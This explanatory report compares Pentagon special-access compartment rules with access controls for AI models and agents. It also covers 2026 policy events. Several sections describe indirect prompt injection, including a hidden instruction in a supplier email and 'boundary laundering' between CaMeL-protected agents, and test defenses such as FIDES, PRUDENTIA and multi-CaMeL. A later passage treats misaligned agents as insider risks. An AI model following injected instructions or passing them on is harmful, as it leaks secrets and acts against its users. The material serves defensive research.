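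**Secrecy rules don't keep data accurate.** The "no write down" rule lets an Unclassified program add to a Top Secret file, so false information can move up as easily as true information. Bell and LaPadula mentioned integrity only as a further requirement that designers might impose. For AI agents, integrity matters as much as secrecy.

A SAP network also needs authorization before it may hold secrets. Its owners document the security controls, assessors test them, and an authorizing official appointed by the cognizant authority decides in writing whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Many programs run on separate networks, so one wrong label exposes less information.

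### Training a model on several compartments

An AI model's weights are computed from all its training documents. By Denning's rule, the weights should have the join of every label in the training data, and so should every answer. If developers train one model on ten Top Secret compartments, only a person with access to all ten can safely read what it writes. Anyone who wants to offer the model to a wider group has to rely on it to keep what it learned from each compartment separate.

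Dividing the model into compartments after training doesn't look promising. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that engineers can rarely separate one group's knowledge from the model's general abilities without damaging the model.

Researchers have tried to build the permissions in from the start. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) describes one such design, PermLLM (2025), in which developers divide the data by domain, such as finance, and fine-tune on each part. They can do this with *adapters*, small sets of extra weights trained on one group's data and attached to a shared model. If the software loads only the adapters that a user is entitled to, the model can't leak secrets stored in the others.

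Separate adapters come close to real compartments, provided that nobody trained the shared model on secrets and that ordinary software, not the model, picks the adapters. They handle combinations of compartments less well. Ten compartments allow 1,023 combinations of one or more, so developers must either train an adapter for each combination that people actually hold, or load several adapters at once and hope they work well together. When officials move a fact from one compartment to another, developers have to retrain both adapters.

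Other designs put everything into one model and teach it to answer or refuse according to the user's role. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* criticizes an earlier attempt for relying on small, simplified sets of invented company data, and warns that such models can seem to respect the limits but then fail on real data or detailed policies. It compares three approaches: instructions in the prompt, a separate step that checks permission before the model answers, and fine-tuning. Models still answered some questions they should have refused and refused some they should have answered.

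Two 2026 designs adjust the model's internal activity as it writes, to steer it toward what the user may see. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control* does this without retraining the model, and *Permit* works similarly. These designs may be useful in an ordinary company, but the secrets are still in the weights, so a SAP would depend on the steering working every time. If it failed once in 1,000 answers and staff asked 5,000 questions a day, the system could leak secrets five times a day.

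### Filtering before the model reads

It is safer to keep the secrets out of the weights. In a *retrieval* system, the documents stay in a database. When someone asks a question, ordinary software searches the database and gives the model the relevant passages. The software can first compare the user's label with each document's label, as Bell and LaPadula proposed, and pass on only passages from documents the user is allowed to open.

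*Permit* notes that such systems often either filter the documents they retrieve or redact sensitive fields from the final answer. Filtering is much stronger, because if the jammer file never reaches the model, no question can get it out. Redaction has to catch the secret in whatever form the model expresses it. It might remove the jammer's frequency from an answer but miss a recommendation to buy a receiver that covers exactly that frequency.

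Filtering depends on correct labels, so if someone files a document in the wrong compartment, the software will give it to readers cleared for that compartment. The model's answer also needs a label, the join of the labels on everything the model read, and so does any saved conversation that a later user might see. Aggregation probably becomes a bigger problem, because a model can compare thousands of individually harmless documents in the time an analyst takes to read a few. Someone allowed to read all of them could already have worked out what they reveal together, but might never have had the time.

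### Agents that strangers can steer

An agent is also vulnerable because it acts on what it reads. In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Computer scientists call such a program a "confused deputy" because it can be tricked into using its rights on behalf of an attacker who lacks them.

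Suppose Abara's agent can read everything in QUIET HARBOR and also handles Abara's mail. A supplier with no access sends a delivery note containing a hidden instruction to reply with the jammer's test results. "No write down" would block that reply, because the supplier's label doesn't dominate the file's. The rule would not stop a hidden instruction to fill the test results with false readings, because that attack misuses Abara's right to change the file and leaks nothing.

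Developers can train models to ignore such instructions or add a detector for them, but determined attackers get around both. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attackers defeated one combination of these defenses in every attempt and 12 others with similar ease. Several research groups have therefore moved the decision out of the model and into ordinary software.

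The simplest step is *least privilege*, giving an agent only the tools that its task requires. A defense called Tool Filter has the model discard unneeded tools before it starts work. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tool Filter cut successful attacks from 152 to 20 in tests. But an agent whose job is to send email must keep the email tool, and an attacker can use that tool.

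### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a more thorough system called FIDES, which gives every piece of data two labels. One lists who may read it, much like a SAP's access list. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. The other is an integrity label, which marks the data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted.

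Before the agent uses a tool, software checks the labels against a fixed policy. The policy can require that no untrusted text influenced the decision to take a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, and that every recipient of a message be allowed to read its contents.

On its own, this would bring many tasks to a halt, because one untrusted email would taint everything the agent did next. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. The planning model sees only a placeholder, and it can send the placeholder to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. Take a request to read three emails and add any meeting they propose to the calendar:

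1. The agent fetches the emails, and the software stores them behind a placeholder.
2. The quarantined model reads them and reports only whether there is a meeting request, yes or no.
3. The planning model sees that one word. If it is "yes," the planning model has the quarantined model extract the date, time and names into another placeholder.
4. The calendar tool receives the details, which the planning model never sees.

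An attacker who controls an email can still change a "no" into a "yes," but can't fit a new instruction into one word. The policy has to allow that small influence for the task to work.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and a set of attacks to hide in the data. In tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when the policy checks were off. When the checks were on, the benchmark's scoring counted three successes, but the researchers inspected these and discounted all of them. They didn't count attacks that changed only the wording of a message and not the agent's actions. That is reasonable for a test of hijacking, but a doctored summary could still mislead a commander.

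The checks were expensive. This table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent with policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Average task completion across the four settings fell from about 84% to 50%. Some of that loss was unavoidable because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. The rest came from GPT-4o's mistakes with the placeholders. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

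Scores under attack are harder to interpret. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some of AgentDojo's attacks overwrite information that the task needs, such as the contents of a bill. The agent then fails the task even if it correctly ignores the attack.

FIDES doesn't stop Denning's implicit flows. An attacker who can see which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may infer something about the secrets it read. Timing and the size of network traffic can also leak information. To block all these leaks, FIDES would have to forbid almost any public action after the agent had read a secret, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive.

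The checks also can't stop the agent from using poor judgment. In one banking task, the agent was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It picked out a large payment and changed the password without reading the payment's description. This didn't break any rules because the agent hadn't read anything untrusted.

Labels rise in FIDES as they did on Multics, because by default an answer inherits the label of everything in the model's context. Costa and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to identify the messages that influenced an answer and generate it again from those alone. The new answer can have a lower label. This could be useful to SAPs, where people still do most of the work of lowering labels.

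### Fewer requests for approval

Many commercial agents avoid the problem by asking for the user's approval before each important action. People who get too many requests start approving them without reading them, so Kolluri and colleagues, most of them also at Microsoft, measured how many approvals an agent needs. An agent with labels has to ask only when an action fails the policy check.

With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. The researchers then built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that gives the planning model the policy so it can plan around it. With no approvals, PRUDENTIA finished 59% of the tasks, FIDES 50% and the ordinary agent 24%. On the newer o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks, 73% against 76%.

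PRUDENTIA avoids some approvals by having the user vouch for a document instead of each action. If a trustworthy email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once and the agent does all ten. This is sensible if the user reads the email carefully, but if they miss a malicious instruction in it, the agent will carry that out too. PRUDENTIA doesn't let users lower a secrecy label in the same way, because the researchers thought that whether to release private information depends too much on the situation.

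PRUDENTIA was also tested on WASP, a set of attacks on agents that use websites. Depending on the model and the site, between 15% and 61% of the attacks diverted an ordinary agent, and none diverted PRUDENTIA. But the agents' only tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, which they could do without reading any untrusted text.

These results assume that people reject every malicious request that reaches them. PRUDENTIA also treats its user, planning model and tools as trusted. It does not defend against a malicious user or an attacker who plants instructions in a tool's description.

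### CaMeL, and agents that instruct other agents

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, is stricter than FIDES about planning. One model sees only the user's request and writes a complete program to carry it out before the agent opens any documents. A quarantined model processes the documents. Software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before each use of a tool. What the agent reads can determine which branch of the program runs, but it can't add steps.

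*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping "comparable task performance." The performance claim seems generous, since Kolluri and colleagues put the performance loss from systems of this kind at up to 30%. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on AssetOpsBench, where a lead agent delegates professional tasks to four specialists. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so it may keep shrinking as models improve. CaMeL also takes more preparation, because the planning model needs the format of every tool's output in advance.

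Peters-Gill and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether CaMeL still protects agents that work in teams. They set up three agents, each with its own CaMeL: a lead agent, and a database agent and a messaging agent that it could instruct. The user wanted the agents to summarize some job applications and send the summary to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One database entry contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address.

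The database agent and the lead agent both treated the entry as untrusted data, and neither changed its plan. Then the lead agent put the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treats whatever the lead agent tells it as a trusted request. The messaging agent wrote a new plan, sent the summary to Julie and emailed a copy to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering." They prove that, under mild assumptions, any such team with a source of untrusted data is vulnerable to it, however well CaMeL protects each member.

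Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. Instructions go through one, and software refuses to let anything that came from a tool enter it. Data goes through the other, and its labels travel with it. The researchers adapted AgentDojo for teams and ran 949 attacks on each model under each arrangement. These are the shares that succeeded:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
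|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL cost another 3.2 points on average, and less than one point for the two strongest models.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but that doesn't show it is safe, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed and public. The researchers point to a larger exercise in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model tested. A structural defense matters most against attackers who adapt, and a SAP has to expect them.

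The evidence on compartments has a bigger gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off CaMeL's rules about who may receive which data, because the results would have depended on the rules they chose. They measured whether an attacker could make the agents take a new action, but not whether a secret could leave its compartment through an action the user had requested. If Abara asked a team of agents to send the decoy's schedule to a planner, and the lead agent added a paragraph from the jammer file by mistake, only those missing rules could stop the paragraph from being sent. Multi-CaMeL preserves the labels that such rules would need, but someone still has to write the rules and label the files correctly.

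## How are governments and AI developers restricting access to data and models now?

In 2026 the Pentagon pushed to open more of its data to AI models, while AI developers and the White House put new limits on who could use the most capable models. Several of these arrangements borrow methods from SAPs, such as lists of approved people and closed rooms, but nobody has publicly identified any of them as a SAP. A SAP must protect classified information, and normally one of a few senior officials must first have found the ordinary rules too weak.

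### The January 2026 memo

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, signed an AI strategy on January 9, 2026. The Department of War (2026) memo starts seven projects with monthly progress reports. One of them, GenAI.mil, is supposed to give about three million civilian and military staff access to leading commercial models "at all classification levels." Two others develop AI agents, one for office work and one for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

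The models need data, so Hegseth also changed the rules for getting it:

- Each service and agency had 30 days to hand over its current data catalogs, which list its data, its systems and the ways to get into them at every classification level.
- The Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's AI work, may order the release of any department data "to cleared users with valid purpose, consistent with security guidelines."
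- An organization that refuses one of the office's requests has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering. The under secretary can resolve the matter or take it to the deputy secretary.
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board, which the same under secretary sets up, may waive requirements that don't come from a statute.

Hegseth also wants the newest models deployed within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time to test each one before it handles secrets. He wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

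The memo doesn't define "valid purpose," which sounds similar to need to know. The department's SAP manual ties need to know to specific information that a person requires for official work. An engineer building an agent to predict shortages of spare parts has a valid purpose, but the memo doesn't require anyone to check whether that engineer needs the repair records of a particular submarine.

The bigger change is that the holder of a secret now has to justify withholding it. Ordinarily, a colleague who wants the secret has to convince the holder that they need it. Under the memo, the AI office can order the release, and a holder who objects has a week to convince an official whose job includes speeding up AI. Hegseth could answer that he is enforcing an old duty, since the White House order on classification already tells agency heads to make secrets as accessible as possible to eligible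 people. But a request on behalf of a model may cover a whole database and everyone who will later put questions to the model, whereas the holder used to consider one colleague and one file.

### Does the memo cover SAP data?

The memo doesn't mention SAPs, and the phrase "all classification levels" doesn't settle whether it covers them, because a SAP isn't a level. Read literally, "any" department data includes SAP data. But a release must be consistent with security guidelines, which presumably include the SAP manual. The AI office therefore probably can't order the fictional jammer's files released to someone who has a Top Secret clearance and a good reason to see them but hasn't been read into the program.

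The Barrier Removal Board makes this less certain. The SAP directive, instruction and manual are the department's own rules, so the board could in principle waive the nomination or the questionnaire. But it couldn't waive the notices to Congress that section 119 requires, or set aside the president's order that makes need to know a condition of access to classified information.

The under secretary who hears refusals and sets up the board is also one of the five SAP oversight authorities. The same official must therefore keep certain SAPs within their approved limits and remove obstacles to AI projects. This may help when a dispute involves both duties, since the under secretary knows what is at stake, but the duties will sometimes conflict.

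A catalog entry for an unacknowledged program would reveal that the program exists, just as a file name can. A service could keep such entries in a catalog that only people in the program can open, but then the AI office's own list would be incomplete. Hegseth sent out the memo with a classified annex on special initiatives, which may contain rules for SAPs.

### Commercial models on classified networks

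Eight months later, the department had not reached Hegseth's goal for GenAI.mil. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the portal on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), but *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) still described GenAI.mil as an unclassified tool in September. The department also runs commercial models on classified networks, through other suppliers and under different security arrangements.

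Much of the work on those networks in 2026 went into removing Anthropic as a supplier. Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on use for "all lawful purposes" and, when talks failed, designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic is contesting the designation in court. On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

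A security officer can debrief a person in a day, but removing Anthropic's models took months because the military and its other contractors had built them deeply into their systems. Michael said the department's mistake had been to rely on a single model. Using several makes it easier to drop any one of them, although each new supplier presumably brings engineers who need access to a classified network.

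Models on GenAI.mil can take few actions. One official told Vincent that users couldn't build agents on it or connect it to their inboxes, and that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. Access may be uneven, since the AI office was training Pacific Fleet sailors to build agents in July. The lack of connections frustrates users, but it also means that an attacker who hides instructions in an email has no tools to exploit.

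Officials also told Vincent about "government-tuned" models on the portal. Any data used to tune a model for an unclassified portal should itself be unclassified, because the model's weights inherit the labels of all their training data.

### Letting AI assign the labels

The Pentagon also wants AI to help assign the labels that control which people and models may read a file. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). A small deployment should begin within six months. If it works, the system will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have always made.

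The case for automating classification labels is strong. An Air Force notice in August described hundreds of officials working with outdated programs, frequent overclassification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabeling and help allies get information sooner. He thought most of the information isn't sensitive enough for a wrong label to do much harm.

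Wallin also warned that AI could misclassify faster than people do. If the system wrongly cleared one page in 1,000 (a hypothetical rate), it would make 140,000 mistakes in the paper backlog alone. Staff also spread errors in original decisions by copying them into new documents. And an adversary can piece together a secret from individually harmless documents, which is easier when a machine releases them quickly.

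The pilot could help a SAP by catching files in the wrong compartment. But a tool that checks labels in every compartment has to read every compartment, and most of the people who now decide those labels are not allowed to do that. The Pentagon did not immediately answer Lawrence's question about which AI models the pilot would use.

### Compartments inside AI companies

A model's weights are the easiest of an AI company's secrets to lock up, because they are very large files that can be kept on a few guarded servers. An earlier report by RAND, an American research institute, set five security levels for weights, from SL1 to SL5. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) says that SL1 should stop amateur hackers, and SL5 should stop the world's best cyber-espionage organizations, which have a thousand staff or more. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told AI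 Frontiers that the SL5 rules would apply only to small groups working directly on the most advanced models. Most work at an AI company doesn't require anyone to read the full weights.

Guarding the weight files doesn't fully protect a model that the public can use. A competitor can train a smaller model to imitate its answers, and researchers have extracted parts of one OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Nevo told AI Frontiers in April 2025 that there was no way to connect a model to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights.

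The ideas behind a model are harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight may exist in code, on a slide, in a chat message and in several people's heads at once, and some insights fit into a few sentences. Experts at RAND's workshop said that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

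Such leaks can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Two years of progress at that rate is three halvings, so a rival two years behind that stole every important idea would need about one-eighth as much computing power as it otherwise would for the same result, if it also had the engineers and data to use those ideas. A stolen training method can also improve every model the thief builds afterward, whereas stolen weights provide one working model.

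Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartments the central principle for protecting insights. They want fewer people to know a complete method and fewer computers to hold it, with stricter separation at each level:

| Level | Main measures | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Ordinary good security practice | Small |
| 3 | Formal classification of data, insider-threat programs, divided networks, checks on suppliers | Noticeable, but workable for a normal company |
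| 4 and 5 | Isolated rooms shielded against eavesdropping, vetting to government standards, limits on researchers' travel and communication | Changes how the whole company operates |

Levels 4 and 5 come close to the conditions of a SAP, and some of their measures may be impossible without the government's help. A company can't run a security clearance investigation by itself. It would also struggle to copy the SAP rule on citizenship, because nearly half of the top AI researchers come originally from China, according to an estimate cited by AI Frontiers.

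RAND based its levels on a literature search and the judgment of 20 experts, not on a count of actual leaks. The experts rated human spying and careless staff as serious risks even when the adversary is weak. That seems right for secrets short enough to share in conversation, and these risks limit how much encryption and locked servers can protect. RAND describes what each level would require but does not recommend that companies adopt any particular one.

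Some companies have already begun to compartmentalize their research. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting." During development of its o1 model, only staff who had been read in to the project could discuss it in shared office space. The term "read in" comes from government, and the rule resembles a briefing for a single compartment. But companies use tenting under their own policies to protect trade secrets. The government doesn't have to approve it, and no law requires companies to report it to Congress.

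A criminal case suggests how someone might get around such a rule. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Staff had found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that officials believe it was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology.

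The engineer had no authority to enter that room or attend its meetings, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarizes the complaint. Prosecutors say he had used an office tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. They also accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones, and allege a connection with the Saudi government, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). None of this has been proved, and he is presumed innocent.

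If the allegations are true, the company had a correct list of who could attend meetings but didn't secure the room, and its calendars revealed where important conversations would take place. SAPs guard against both problems by using accredited rooms and sometimes keeping a program's existence secret. A company that wants the same protection has to hide some ordinary office information from most of its staff.

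### Different users, different safeguards

Developers also restrict what outsiders can do with a finished model. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which is meant for work those safeguards would block.

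OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber serves a similar purpose for people who defend computer systems. When it launched in February 2026, individual users could verify their identity, businesses could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to a smaller, invitation-only program. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, lists both Trusted Access for Cyber and a separate GPT-5.5 Cyber among OpenAI's tiers.

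Staged access is older than these products. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, and released it in steps because the company worried about disinformation. RUSI sees the current tiers as an extension of that practice. It accepts that there are good reasons to give vetted experts versions with fewer guardrails.

Access tiers resemble SAPs in that people must apply and be approved, but the two protect different things. A person admitted to a SAP learns a secret, while someone admitted to Mythos can use the model and may learn nothing about how it works. The government can't take back what an engineer has learned about a stealth aircraft, but the company can cut off a customer it no longer trusts. The customer still keeps anything it has already found with the model, such as a flaw in a bank's software.

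Access granted to a whole organization or team is also checked less strictly than access to a SAP, which approves each person by name. If a hospital's security department has 40 people, the developer may trust the hospital to decide which of them should use the model. That is probably necessary at this scale, but the developer also depends on the hospital to notice when one of them changes jobs.

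Another weakness of giving one model two sets of safeguards is that the dangerous ability is in the weights of both versions. Anyone who can use prompts to get past the public version's safeguards gets part of what the restricted version offers. This would be a serious flaw in a SAP, which exists to keep information from people without approval. Separate models would give better protection, but each would have to be trained and tested.

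RUSI's main complaint is about accountability. It asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what someone excluded from a tier can do about it. Some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have received. The Pentagon's rules for SAPs offer little to rejected candidates, but they are public, and people who lose access can usually ask for an explanation and reconsideration. AI developers can decide for themselves how much of this to offer.

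### Government access before release

An executive order that President Trump signed in early June 2026 sets up a voluntary preview of "covered models" for the US government, up to 30 days before release and ahead of any other trusted partner. The threshold for a covered model is classified. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which gives the EU's AI Office published legal powers to demand information and evaluate models. RUSI considers government access to models less of a problem than the secrecy of the criteria.

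RUSI's objection is fair, though some of the secrecy may be justified. An adversary could learn what the government fears most from a detailed threshold for, say, weapons-related abilities. But a company can't easily judge whether its model is covered without knowing the threshold, so the government presumably has to share it with at least a few of the company's staff.

No public evidence indicates that the preview is a SAP. It gives the government access to a company's secret, whereas a SAP limits access to the government's own secrets. Officials could have put the threshold or the test results into a compartment, but they could also protect them as ordinary classified information.

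The preview may not really be voluntary, either. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA, which breaks codes and protects the government's own, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime." The article doesn't name the models or its sources, so it is hard to tell how often this happens or what authority officials relied on. VandeHei calls the arrangement smart and proactive.

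### The June export-control order

In one public intervention, on June 12, ten days after the executive order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. According to RUSI, Lutnick cited technologies essential to national security, and there was a dispute over a "jailbreak," a way of getting past the model's safeguards.

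The Commerce Department had ordered a restriction by nationality, but Anthropic cut off every customer, American or not, to avoid the difficulty of complying selectively. The company evidently had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign. It restored the models on July 1. A SAP can remove one group in a day because officials have already recorded who each member is. A company with millions of customers would have to ask all of them to prove their citizenship to collect the same information.

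The June order also restricted access by nationality more strictly than the SAP rules, which can admit some citizens of allied countries. The passage RUSI quotes has no such exception, so a British safety researcher at Anthropic lost access on the same terms as a stranger in a hostile country.

Export controls and SAPs rest on different laws. Export controls can apply to unclassified technology that a private company owns, so officials didn't have to find that ordinary classification was inadequate. They acted by letter, without the 30-day wait that Congress imposes on a new SAP. RUSI expects other countries to conclude that they could lose access to an American model overnight, and to invest in their own or turn to models whose weights anyone can download. The controls would then drive away some customers the US government would like to keep.

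### The cryptography findings

The most disputed restriction of the year concerns research that few people have seen. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in part of the mathematics behind internet encryption while testing models not yet released. The companies confirmed this in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public.

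VandeHei reports that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had been telling the government about their progress since the summer. They had not cracked the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On December 2 the NSA called for the move to post-quantum systems to speed up immediately. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that the NSA said AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems now in use.

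The public received mixed signals that week. The NSA and two other government bodies announced on the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat." Anthropic had just published a theoretical attack on some of the newer, post-quantum methods, but it was unrelated to the private findings, and independent experts considered it impractical. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, and that Bitcoin's price plunged.

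Officials had reportedly wanted to go further than a warning. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times story of December 3 based on unnamed sources. According to the story, the NSA had asked the two companies some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. VandeHei also reports that the administration requested a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company agreed. One fear was that China would steal the work.

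On December 8, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The reports and the NSA's account might both be true if officials made an informal request that the agency doesn't regard as slowing AI, but one of them may be wrong.

The companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards so that their models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. In their statement, they defend the testing, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and they don't announce a pause.

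The small team in the reported request looks like the closest thing here to a SAP, because a short list of people would hold a specific secret with an agency overseeing them. But the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces, commissions or controls, and this research belongs to private companies. The NSA could classify its own analysis of the findings and place it in a compartment without anyone outside knowing.

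| Arrangement | What it protects | Who controls access | Status, as far as the public knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 memo | Pentagon data | Holders of the data, whom the AI office can overrule | Not a SAP; it widens access |
| OpenAI's "tents" | Research ideas | The company | Resembles a SAP compartment |
| Mythos 5.2 and Trusted Access for Cyber | Use of risky abilities | The developers | Resembles a SAP's admission process |
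| Preview before release | Nothing directly; it gives the government an early look | The company, under pressure | Not a SAP; the threshold is classified |
| June export-control order | Use of two models | The Commerce Department | Not a SAP |
| Reported NSA request | Findings about encryption | The companies, perhaps with the NSA | Resembles a SAP most closely |

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, objects to slowing the research down, though she supports closer coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. She also argues that no one can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies.

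Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the two AI companies, which quote her in their statement, also have a commercial interest in continuing. Even so, the evidence supports her on one important point. Two companies found such weaknesses independently within months, so a third group, perhaps in China, may well do the same. A pause in two American laboratories would not delay that group, and it could leave defenders knowing less than the attacker.

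Her argument is weaker against restricting the work to a small team than against pausing it. A small team would make the work harder to steal and could still let it continue, though probably more slowly and with fewer experts to catch mistakes. It also makes sense to keep the methods secret while organizations replace the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own by mid-2027. Many others will take longer, and messages that a spy agency recorded before the change will remain exposed.

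## Which features suit permissions for AI agents, and which do not?

Officials wrote the SAP rules for people, who are in one place at a time, work at human speed and can go to prison for betraying a secret. None of this is true of AI agents, so some of the rules suit agents better than they suit people, and others would fail. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) points out that AI models already have authorized access to classified networks, documents and cleared staff, and such access makes a person an insider risk.

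Some of the rules researchers have proposed for AI agents resemble the Pentagon's rules for SAPs. The comparisons with SAPs and the judgments about which features would work are inferences from the two sets of rules.

### How agents differ from cleared people

An organization can start 1,000 copies of an agent in less time than it takes to read one engineer into a program. Unlike 1,000 people, who would differ in character and judgment, copies that run on the same model share its weaknesses, so a hidden instruction that diverts one may divert the rest. An approval for "the agent" is therefore too broad, and each running copy needs its own identity and permissions.

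Rules that respond only after an incident are a problem for AI agents because agents act so quickly. Security staff in a SAP must report an incident within 24 hours of discovering it, but an agent can open thousands of files in that time. OpenAI's *misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an agent may complete an action before the company's monitoring identifies a concern, and that stopping the agent does not undo the action. A permission system must therefore check irreversible actions before the agent takes them.

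Agents also don't fear prosecution, although the people who deploy them might. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) argues that human institutions have to maintain their compartments through training, monitoring and sanctions, while software can deny an agent the files. An agent without access to a document can't read it, whatever the agent's instructions or incentives. This is an advantage over people, provided the software has no security holes and no other agent passes the document on.

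A person debriefed from a program still remembers its secrets. An agent's memory can be erased, but it may be stored in many places. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) lists caches, search databases, conversation histories, retrieved documents and adapters, which can all accumulate sensitive material from one session to the next. Secrets in a model's weights are even harder to remove. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, notes that many methods for making a model "unlearn" something only hide it. Erasing an agent's memory works best when the secrets never entered the weights and somebody has kept track of every copy.

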